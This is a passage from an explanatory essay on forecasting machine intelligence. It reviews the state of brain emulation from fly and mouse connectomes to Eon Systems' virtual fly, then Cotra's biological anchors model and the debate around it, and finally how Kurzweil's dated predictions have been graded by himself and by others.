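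Schons judges Blue Brain gently, saying that it produced useful tools and data but that several of its goals proved harder than expected. Markram had a supercomputer but had to guess most of the wiring. This fits the main finding of Zanichelli and colleagues, that the chief obstacle to better emulations is a shortage of good experimental data. Faster computers and better algorithms would help much less.

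### The fly

The first connectome of a whole adult fruit-fly brain, published in 2024, has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Proofreading it took 33 person-years, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* In the same year Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation based on it. Its neurons are of the simple kind that add up incoming signals and fire at a threshold, and they all have identical properties. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is

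*w<sub>ij</sub>* = *c* × *s<sub>j</sub>* × *n<sub>ij</sub>*

where *n<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of synapses on the map and *s<sub>j</sub>* is +1 if neuron *j* excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. The constant *c* is the same for the whole brain, and Shiu's team found it by trial and error.

In the model, activating the neurons that detect sugar spread activity to the neurons that make a fly feed, in a pattern reasonably close to recordings from real flies. The model also did well on the circuit for grooming the antennae. This is better support for Kurzweil than anything from the worm, because a map, a list of which connections excite and which inhibit, and a single adjustable number were enough to reproduce parts of a real brain's behaviour without a separate study of each cell.

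It is less clear how far the result extends. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, points out that most of the virtual brain was kept silent during these tests so that it wouldn't interfere, and that the model can't fly, court or learn. Mineault adds that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring drives much of their behavior, whereas learning plays a larger part in the cortex of mammals. Synapse counts might therefore explain less in a mouse or a person.

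Newer maps extend beyond the brain. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord), made with the Janelia research campus. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons and is the largest complete one so far. Another map, published in *Nature* in June, traces the connections between the nervous system and the rest of the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that local circuits control much of the fly's behaviour, which challenges the idea of centralised control. If so, an emulated brain without a nerve cord and a body would lack part of what produces behaviour.

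### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up where Shiu works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes a co-founder calling it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". Posts describing it as an uploaded fly reached millions of people.

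Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the virtual fly works. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts what the fly touches and tastes into activity in the matching sensory neurons of Shiu's model. The model runs, and the software then reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, of which a real fly has over 1,000. Two of them control steering, for example, and another controls forward speed. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into leg movements. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. The demonstration also includes a model of the visual system, but the company calls it "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

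The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the video says little about the brain model, since the body's software does the walking and the connectome only switches routines on and off. With the same body and such a simple setting, even a random signal could look like fly behaviour. The foundation promotes brain emulation, so it has no reason to belittle the field. Kenneth Hayworth, one of Eon's own advisers, said he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

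A fairer test would examine the activity inside the model. As a fly turns, a patch of activity moves round a ring of neurons that works as its compass. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks whether Eon's model showed this signal. Nobody designed the leg-movement software to produce it, so finding it would be real evidence that the model works like a fly's brain. In its own account, Eon concedes most of the criticism. It describes the simulated fly as a platform for research and demonstration, and says it does not prove that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

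After the male fly's map came out in September, hobbyists connected it to video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and judged that most do not show a complete loop from sensation to movement. The developer of one, in which a fly appears to play the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, said it was overtrained on a single track and made little use of what the fly saw.

### Mice and people

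The largest densely mapped piece of a mammal's brain is a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which the MICrONS project published in 2025. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and makes up 0.2% of the mouse's brain. The researchers recorded the neurons' activity before they cut up the tissue, so others can compare what a circuit did with how it was wired. Software found the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. In a similar piece of human cortex, people have fully proofread 104 neurons out of about 16,000.

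Simulations can be much larger than maps if the modellers guess at the wiring. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran 120 times slower than real time and covered about five minutes of brain activity. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Their work shows that computers can handle a network of that size, but it does not show that the network resembles any person's brain.

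The table shows what has been achieved for each animal. The shares recorded are Schons's estimates of the proportion of an animal's neurons that researchers have recorded at once at single-cell resolution.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Share recorded | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | Complete since 1986 | 50% | Crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading due to finish in 2026 | 80% | Responses to visual motion |
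| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete since 2024 | 1% | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the volume, partly proofread | 2% | Part of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the volume, barely proofread | almost none | Full size, with estimated wiring |

### Extrapolating the maps

A forecaster in Kurzweil's style could extrapolate from the two landmark connectomes, the worm's in 1986 with 302 neurons and the fly's in 2024 with 140,000. That is a 464-fold increase, or 8.9 doublings in 38 years, which works out to one doubling every 4.3 years. A human brain has about 614,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, which is another 19.2 doublings. At the same pace, a human connectome would arrive around 2107. At Kurzweil's usual rate of one doubling a year, it would arrive in 2043.

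However, the calculation uses only two data points, and an exponential curve can be drawn through any two, so it can't show that growth was exponential. Growth wasn't steady either. At the start of 2023 the worm was still the only adult animal with a complete published connectome, so the same method would have shown no growth in 37 years. The number of neurons is also a poor measure of the work involved, because proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron, which is bigger and has more branches, can take 40 hours or more. Measured by volume, the increase from the worm's whole body (0.002 cubic millimetres) to the fly's brain (0.04) is only a factor of 20. A human brain is about 30 million times larger than a fly's, so at that rate mapping one would take more than 200 years.

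In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers can record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from a million neurons to 86 billion, roughly the number in a human brain, would take about 115 years. Zanichelli and colleagues use a broader measure, which multiplies the number of neurons by how often the equipment samples them. This measure has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. Since the 1980s, according to their summary, it has grown fivefold per decade, doubling every 4.3 years.

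Kurzweil was probably right that the growth is exponential, but his rate was much too high. A measure that doubled every year from 2008 to 2025 would have grown 130,000-fold, over a thousand times as much as recording did. Growth in recording may also reach a physical limit, because light scatters in brain tissue and electrodes damage it. Schons thinks recording a whole mouse brain neuron by neuron may not happen until late this century, if at all.

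Researchers would then have to work out what a mammal's neurons do from their structure and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues favour learning this relationship in small animals, where scientists can measure both the wiring and the activity, and applying it to larger brains. Nobody yet knows whether it will hold there.

### What a mouse map would cost

The cost of mapping a brain depends heavily on proofreading, which AI has started to take over. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading, according to Schons. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, and the whole project could last 17 years.

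In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program that learned what real neurons look like from thousands of proofread examples. It rejects implausible joins that people previously had to catch, and Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. Applying that reduction to Wellcome's estimate lowers the cost of proofreading to between $90 million and $260 million, and the total to roughly $290 million to $560 million. Nobody has yet tested the program on a whole mouse brain.

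Two other techniques could lower the cost further. In expansion microscopy, a gel swells the tissue until its synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and dyes can then mark particular molecules. The research organisation E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins, which makes neurons easier to tell apart. Schons thinks all three advances together could produce a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, although elsewhere in the same essay he estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions. Scaling up from the mouse at present costs, he estimates about $100 billion for a first human connectome.

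A sudden saving like this is another reason to distrust the 83-year extrapolation. An 80-fold improvement equals more than six doublings, which would have taken 27 years at the old pace. But the improvement applies only to mapping, and research on the worm has shown how little can be done with a map without the other data.

### Whether emulation could come first

Zanichelli and colleagues think that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and small fish, could arrive within the decade for low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons estimates that these will take three to eight years. He suggests the 2030s and about $1 billion for a convincing mouse emulation, and the late 2040s and tens of billions for a human one. The human figure is lower than his estimate for mapping a human brain alone at today's costs, so he must expect costs to keep falling. He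 calls these dates optimistic and allows another ten years for the mouse and another 20 to 50 for the human. The first human emulation would probably be a composite of many people's data rather than a copy of one person.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute likewise estimated that emulating a fly or zebrafish brain would take three to eight years and a human brain a few decades. Its estimate isn't independent confirmation, because Anton Arkhipov, one of its scientists, co-wrote the report. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that another co-author, Shiu, owns a stake in Eon. People who work on a technology may be too hopeful about it, so it is more significant that none of them expects a human emulation soon.

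More money might bring the dates forward. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, or fewer than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. Funding for all basic neuroscience has averaged about $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades, while spending on AI chips in 2025 was nearly 400 times that amount.

AI could also speed up the research, as it has with proofreading. Schons doubts that it will transform the whole process, because much of the remaining work is preparing, cutting and imaging tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast that can go. Even if he is wrong, emulation is unlikely to be the first form of machine intelligence, because an AI able to do decades of neuroscience in a few years would probably already count as machine intelligence, or be close to it.

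Emulation therefore has a realistic chance of arriving first only if other kinds of AI stall for twenty years or more. Kurzweil's plan is less demanding, since he wants the brain's principles and not a complete copy, and someone could find a useful principle in the fly's wiring at any time. But if machine intelligence arrives by 2029, its builders will almost certainly have found the program by training it.

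## Dating machine intelligence from the cost of training it

If engineers find programs by training them, a forecaster can use the brain as a measure of size without knowing how it works. The forecaster then estimates how much computation it takes to train a brain-sized network, and when somebody will be able to pay for it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. Her method treats computation as "a key bottleneck to AI progress", in the words of Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*.

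Cotra forecast "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, defines in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". Cotra has in mind a jump in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Transformative AI is not quite the same as human-level AI, because a system might cause that jump without matching people at everything.

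### From the brain to a training bill

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) puts the brain's computation at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in her central estimate. She assumes that human designs will be less efficient than evolved ones, so she estimates that a transformative model will need ten times as much, or 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP for each second of experience. Existing networks do a fairly stable amount of arithmetic per parameter (an adjustable number, usually the strength of a connection). From that ratio she infers a network of about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

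She then estimates the cost of training it:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*<sup>*α*</sup>

*F* is the FLOP per second of experience and *P* is the number of parameters. *K* and *α* are constants that she fitted to earlier networks, with *α* about 0.8, so *KP*<sup>*α*</sup> is the number of training examples. *H* is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience needed to determine whether the model did well. This is about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but might be years for one that learns to master new professions.

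If *H* is 32 seconds, one example takes about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. Cotra's median for a short horizon is 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, enough for roughly 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> examples, or one for every ten parameters. If *H* is about a year, her median is ten million times higher.

She calls *H* her biggest source of uncertainty. Some researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next would make up nearly all of the training, because the concepts a model learns that way carry over to longer tasks. Others expected long tasks to need long training examples. She tried a compromise in which a fixed share of the data trains the quickest skills, the same share of the remainder trains the next quickest, and so on. A share of 80% gives an average horizon of 15 minutes, and a share of 20% gives 4.4 years.

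Cotra therefore used three neural-network anchors with different horizons and added three anchors with other starting points. Each anchor's weight is her probability that it is about right.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples of about 32 seconds | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
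| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, examples of about 5 years | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Examples of about a year | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| More than any of these | | | 10% |

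The lifetime figure starts from 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand because networks learn much less efficiently than children. OpenAI's GPT-3 had trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. She still doubted the anchor, because if it were right, some company could probably have built a transformative model already and profited greatly. She ruled out any requirement below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which DeepMind had already used to train a program that plays *StarCraft II*, and discounted requirements up to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. That raised the lifetime median to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

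The genome anchor uses the same point Kurzweil made, that a small genome gives rise to the brain. Cotra doubts that engineers could soon design a network that does the brain's work with only 750 million parameters, since they would need a method of building a brain as good as the genome's. She finds the anchor more plausible as a guide to how much a network must learn over long horizons.

For the evolution anchor, she assumes that our ancestors were mostly worm-sized, with 10<sup>21</sup> alive at any time over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, each doing 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s. She regards the total as close to an upper bound, because machine learning had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used.

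### When somebody can pay

Algorithms improve, so the FLOP figures apply only to someone using the methods of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra forecast three things:

1. Spending: the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The cost would then double every two to two and a half years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.
2. Price: a dollar would buy 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2025, doubling every two and a half years.
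3. Algorithms: the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

She puts half of her probability below about 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, so her median date is roughly when a developer could afford that much computation. On her inputs, the largest training run in 2047 costs about $450 billion, and a dollar buys 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. If better algorithms halve the computation required every three years, each FLOP in 2047 also achieves as much as about 500 did in 2020. Multiplying the spending, the FLOP per dollar and the algorithmic gain gives about 4 × 10<sup>34</sup>, slightly more than the 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> required.

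*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Hadshar, reports that the full model gives a probability of about 8% that the computation will be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability levels off because Cotra assumes that transformative AI will not arrive this century if it needs more computation than the evolution anchor. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, says the probability reaches 50% in 2052. Cotra's own median was 2050.

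Rapid growth in training compute can close a large gap in a few years, but rising spending limits how long it can continue. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Reaching 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP would require a 2,000-fold increase, which takes 4.7 years at fivefold growth a year (log 2,000 ÷ log 5). If chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, as it has lately, spending on the largest run would have to rise about 300-fold in that time, which is enormous but perhaps possible. Reaching 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP at the same pace would take 11 years and a roughly 700,000-fold rise in spending. Starting from $100 million in 2025, that would mean about $70 trillion for a single run. Long before then, most of the progress would have to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms.

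In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because she had overestimated the price of computing. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used as a reference, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price, and engineers were getting about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. These corrections raised her estimate for 2025 about tenfold, to 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per dollar. At the growth rates in her model, that moves the median only three or four years earlier. Much of the rest of the shift came from changes in her views, including greater confidence that training over short horizons would be enough.

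### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thought the whole approach was a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he points out that nobody would forecast machine intelligence for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. That comparison looks absurd because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argues that comparing their computation would look just as absurd to anyone who knew how brains and future AI systems use it.

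Yudkowsky thinks the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building intelligence, and how much hardware each level of knowledge requires. Only the amount of available hardware has a graph. But knowledge mostly accumulates, so the least hardware that any known method needs keeps falling. He concludes that an estimate like the one from evolution is predictably too high, and that a forecaster shouldn't treat it as equally likely to be too high or too low.

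The 20-watt argument works well against anyone who treats the brain's speed as a target in itself, but less well against Cotra's scaling constants, which come from real networks. It does count against her assumption that the network must be roughly as big as a brain, and later evidence supports Yudkowsky on that point. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a large open model of 2025, has about a trillion parameters, about 1/300 of Cotra's central figure. In 2020 she said her framework implied that the networks of the day should be less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, but a program that writes software is hard to place on that scale.

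Yudkowsky also cited Moravec's forecasting record as evidence against the method. By his account, Moravec predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed by 2008, but strong AI did not arrive. However, Moravec gave 2010 as the date for the hardware and about 2028 as the date for human-level machines, so whether his forecast has failed depends on which date is used to judge it.

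Yudkowsky also cited Charles Platt, the critic who had prompted Vinge to give a range of years. "Platt's law" holds that AI forecasts always put success thirty years away, and Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050. Yudkowsky suspected that loosely constrained inputs, especially the one for algorithms, had allowed the model to produce a number that felt right.

### Bounding the date

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He had already written, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He thinks the method survives them because its main use is to set a rough latest date. Once somebody can afford to train a transformative model by brute force, somebody will probably have built one that way or found a cheaper way. If a new kind of AI got there sooner, the forecast would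 still hold as a latest date.

The bound holds only if brute force works at all, which is the main disagreement between Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. Yudkowsky guessed that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to the design would probably succeed, given decades to refine it. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky, but the test isn't clean because developers also added training by trial and error and let models reason at length before answering.

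Cotra took the median of her results as a central estimate, rather than using the results purely as a bound, because cheaper methods might bring the date forward while safety testing, regulation and shortages of data might push it back. Karnofsky also concedes that the method gives people who expect AI sooner on other grounds no reason to change their minds. It is an argument against confidently dismissing the prospect of AI, and Yudkowsky was not dismissing that prospect.

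Karnofsky reads Moravec's prediction as 2010 to 2020 and still finds it impressive, because if transformative AI arrives between 2025 and 2060, Moravec will have come much closer than the many people who didn't think it worth considering. That is a low standard, however, and one fairly good guess can't show that the method behind it was sound. Karnofsky also denies that past forecasts fit Platt's law closely. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew people who had read the same report and settled on 15 years or less.

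### How the inputs turned out

Cotra's 2020 figures imply that the largest training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, based on spending $1 billion at 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar. Grok 4's training is estimated at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. She was nearly right because computing was cheaper than she expected but the largest run also cost less, so the two errors cancelled out.

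One can check the price against Epoch's chip data. A company that runs an average AI chip for four years at a third of its peak speed, using 16-bit arithmetic, gets about 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per dollar if it bought the chip in early 2023, and 3.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> if it bought the chip at the end of 2025. At those rates, the chips for Grok 4's training would have cost $130 million to $340 million, not counting electricity, buildings and staff.

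Cotra's forecast can be compared with those from a tournament on existential risks that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 31 or 32 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events, answered each of three questions close to her inputs.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> (2025) | 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> (2024) | 1.5 to 3.7 × 10<sup>18</sup>, chips only (2023 to 2025) |
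| Years for FLOP per dollar to double | 2.5 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $130 million to $340 million, chips only (2025) |
| Largest run, FLOP | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> (2025) | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> (2024) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> (2025) |
| Years for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Cotra forecast spending on training runs more accurately than the superforecasters did. Hadshar reports that by 2023 training runs had already passed the superforecasters' spending figure for the end of 2024. The superforecasters' answers, put into Cotra's model, give a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI. They were more sceptical than that themselves, and gave it a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070.

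The superforecasters came closer than Cotra on algorithmic progress, where she made her largest error. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on something so broad. Hadshar quotes her acknowledging that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

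Alexander blames this input for most of the model's error in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He cites later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Few improvements were left to find for matching AlexNet, which had become easy, but the most advanced models still had plenty of room for improvement. Using Epoch's data, he puts algorithmic progress at threefold a year and growth in computing at 3.6-fold, for a combined rate of 10.7-fold. Epoch has elsewhere put growth in the largest runs at four- to fivefold a year. Alexander says Cotra and a successor model expected a combined rate of 3.6-fold, but Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 are slower, at between two- and threefold.

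If algorithmic efficiency triples every year from 2020 and Cotra's other inputs stay the same, the largest training run reaches the equivalent of 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP in about 2033 instead of 2047. Using the measured growth in computing as well moves the date to around the end of 2030. Alexander reports that John Crox got a similar date, 2030, by putting Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model.

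Alexander finds this encouraging for forecasting, since one or two corrections produce a date that matches current opinion. But current opinion may be wrong too, and the corrected date hasn't arrived. Yudkowsky's suspicion about adjustable inputs also applies, because nobody can know whether a forecaster who got 2033 from the model in 2020 would have published that date or gone back and raised the FLOP requirements.

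In the retrospective, the critics have a mixed record. Yudkowsky had objected to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. By his reckoning, it implied that researchers could have matched any AI of 2021 using the methods of 2006 and about fifty times the computing power, which he did not believe. He was right that the estimated rate was too slow. He also expected a different kind of AI to overtake deep learning if success took until 2040, but Alexander finds no such shift so far. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that the elaborate model depended on one or two numbers and that Cotra had researched the wrong ones, but he mentioned algorithms almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that Cotra should have used ranges instead of single values for the price trend and algorithmic progress. With ranges, the model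 would have given early dates more than a small chance.

Alexander's argument against the short-horizon anchor is less convincing, because Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, not the length of the tasks the finished system can do. He rules the anchor out on the grounds that AI systems already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without having transformed the world. But if a model trained mostly to predict the next word can work for hours, that is some evidence that short training examples are enough. It is not decisive, because recent models also train on longer tasks.

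### If the growth slows

Experts have predicted a slowdown in the growth of training compute before. In 2022 *AI and Compute*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said the previous decade's growth almost certainly could not continue, because of cost, a limited supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors. It was right about the pace. An influential 2018 analysis had found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Later work with more data found a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold growth a year, which is still extremely fast.

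A further slowdown would do more damage than Cotra's method suggests, because she forecast algorithmic progress separately from computing. Researchers need computers to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the connection as

*dA/dt* ∝ *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>*E*<sup>*λ*</sup>

where *A* is the efficiency of algorithms, *E* is the computing spent on experiments, and *β* and *λ* are positive constants. Dividing by *A* gives a growth rate proportional to *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>/*A*<sup>*β*</sup>. That rate stays steady only if *A*<sup>*β*</sup> keeps pace with *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>, so in the long run algorithms improve at *λ*/*β* times the exponential growth rate of experimental computing.

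Suppose that the recent annual rates, 3.6-fold for computing and threefold for algorithms, are such a steady state. If growth in computing fell to 1.5-fold a year, algorithmic progress would eventually fall to about 1.4-fold, and the combined rate would drop from nearly elevenfold to about twofold. Anyone who extrapolates recent growth to 2030 is therefore assuming that spending will rise fast enough to sustain both computing growth and algorithmic progress. The model may exaggerate the slowdown, since researchers can also make progress by thinking harder about the experiments they can run.

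### What deep learning owes to neuroscience

Cotra could leave the brain's design out of her forecast because ordinary neural networks are built on few assumptions about it. But earlier researchers did borrow from biology. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simplified neurons that either fire or stay silent, and in the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built a machine that learned by adjusting the connections between such units. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980 was modeled on Hubel and Wiesel's findings in the visual cortex, where some cells respond to an edge in one place and others to the same edge anywhere nearby. Yann LeCun and others developed that arrangement into convolutional networks, such as AlexNet. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, drew on experiments with animals, and neuroscientists later used its mathematics to explain signals carried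 by the brain chemical dopamine.

The most important parts of current systems are based much less on the brain. Backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust each connection, comes from calculus, and neuroscientists have not found the brain doing it in that form. Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, for translation in 2017. It spread partly because it trains efficiently on chips that do many calculations at once. Its central operation, called attention, has little in common with attention in the brain.

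Kurzweil was right that simple units, repeated in layers and trained on examples, could achieve a great deal. But nearly all the biology that engineers used dates from before 1990, and they did not need the detailed brain scans or working models of brain regions on which he based his predicted date.

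## How the forecasts have fared and what is expected now

Engineers did not take the route to machine intelligence that Kurzweil expected, but his dates could still turn out to be right. He has published dated predictions since the 1980s, and enough of the dates have passed for others to check his record.

### Kurzweil grades himself

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) divided his description of 2009 into 147 predictions and graded each one. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%.

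By "essentially correct" Kurzweil means that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. He defends this by saying that the book dated its predictions by decade rather than by year, and that his critics had thought such things were decades or centuries away, if they happened at all. That is a fair answer to someone who said they would never happen. But Kurzweil also presents his method as a guide to timing. He writes that most inventions fail because they arrive too early or too late, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he makes the same point about technology companies in his talks. An inventor who launched a product based on a forecast that was three years early could easily go bankrupt before the market appeared.

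Some of the grades Kurzweil gave his own predictions are generous. He had predicted computers "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct, citing iPods worn on sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and he called this essentially correct. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on a person's desk, and he suggested that the separate cores inside a processor would soon push the total higher.

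Kurzweil repeated the 86% figure to Fortune in 2017, specifying that 78% had been right to the year, and named self-driving cars by 2009 as a miss. AI for Good, a United Nations programme, quotes him as claiming that "86% were correct to the year", which is more than he claimed in his own paper. The programmer Dan Luu cites the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeating the figure as a "stunning" accuracy rate.

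### Other people grade him

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them. The volunteers marked each statement true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or said they couldn't decide. Nine worked for him directly, and a second group took part through Youtopia, a volunteering website. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages for that round.

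| Year predicted | Graders | Statements | True or nearly | Partly true or undecided | False or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia group | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Differences in counting explain a little of the gap. Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the same text into different numbers of predictions, and when one prediction fails, several others that depend on it can fail too. One volunteer mentioned two statements about roads. The first, that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, was false, and the second, that local roads would still be mostly conventional, was true but took little foresight. As a rough check, if all 25 of Armstrong's extra statements were failures and all the predictions Kurzweil counted as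 correct really were, he would still have scored 127 out of 172, or 74%.

Most of the disagreement must therefore come from how the predictions were judged. Readers of Armstrong's post suggested reasons for this. Kurzweil's wording is often loose, and he reads it more charitably than strangers do. One reader thought Kurzweil says "common" where other people would say "commercially available". Volunteers may also have been unaware of products that existed in 2009, while Kurzweil tends to think new products are more widespread than they are. Nobody tested these explanations against one another, but the difference between Armstrong's two groups shows how much the results depend on the grader.

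Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He thought that even a 30% success rate was far better than chance, because the predictions were specific and could fail in many ways. That is plausible, but no one has worked out how many would have come true by chance. It would be better to compare them with the predictions of other well-informed people in 1999, but nobody collected a matching set.

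Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse. All 34 volunteers agreed on only five statements, all about virtual reality or simulated touch, and they marked all five false. Kurzweil had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that a person might not know whether someone was really in the room. He did better on privacy, predicting both strong encryption and databases that record nearly everyone's movements.

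A reader who reviewed the list in 2020 thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done well on software. There was no sign of carbon nanotube chips. Speech recognition and live translation had arrived, mostly in the last few years of the decade. Kurzweil had also expected neural networks and genetic algorithms to take up most of the world's computing by 2019. His forecast for neural networks looks much better in 2026 than it did in 2020.

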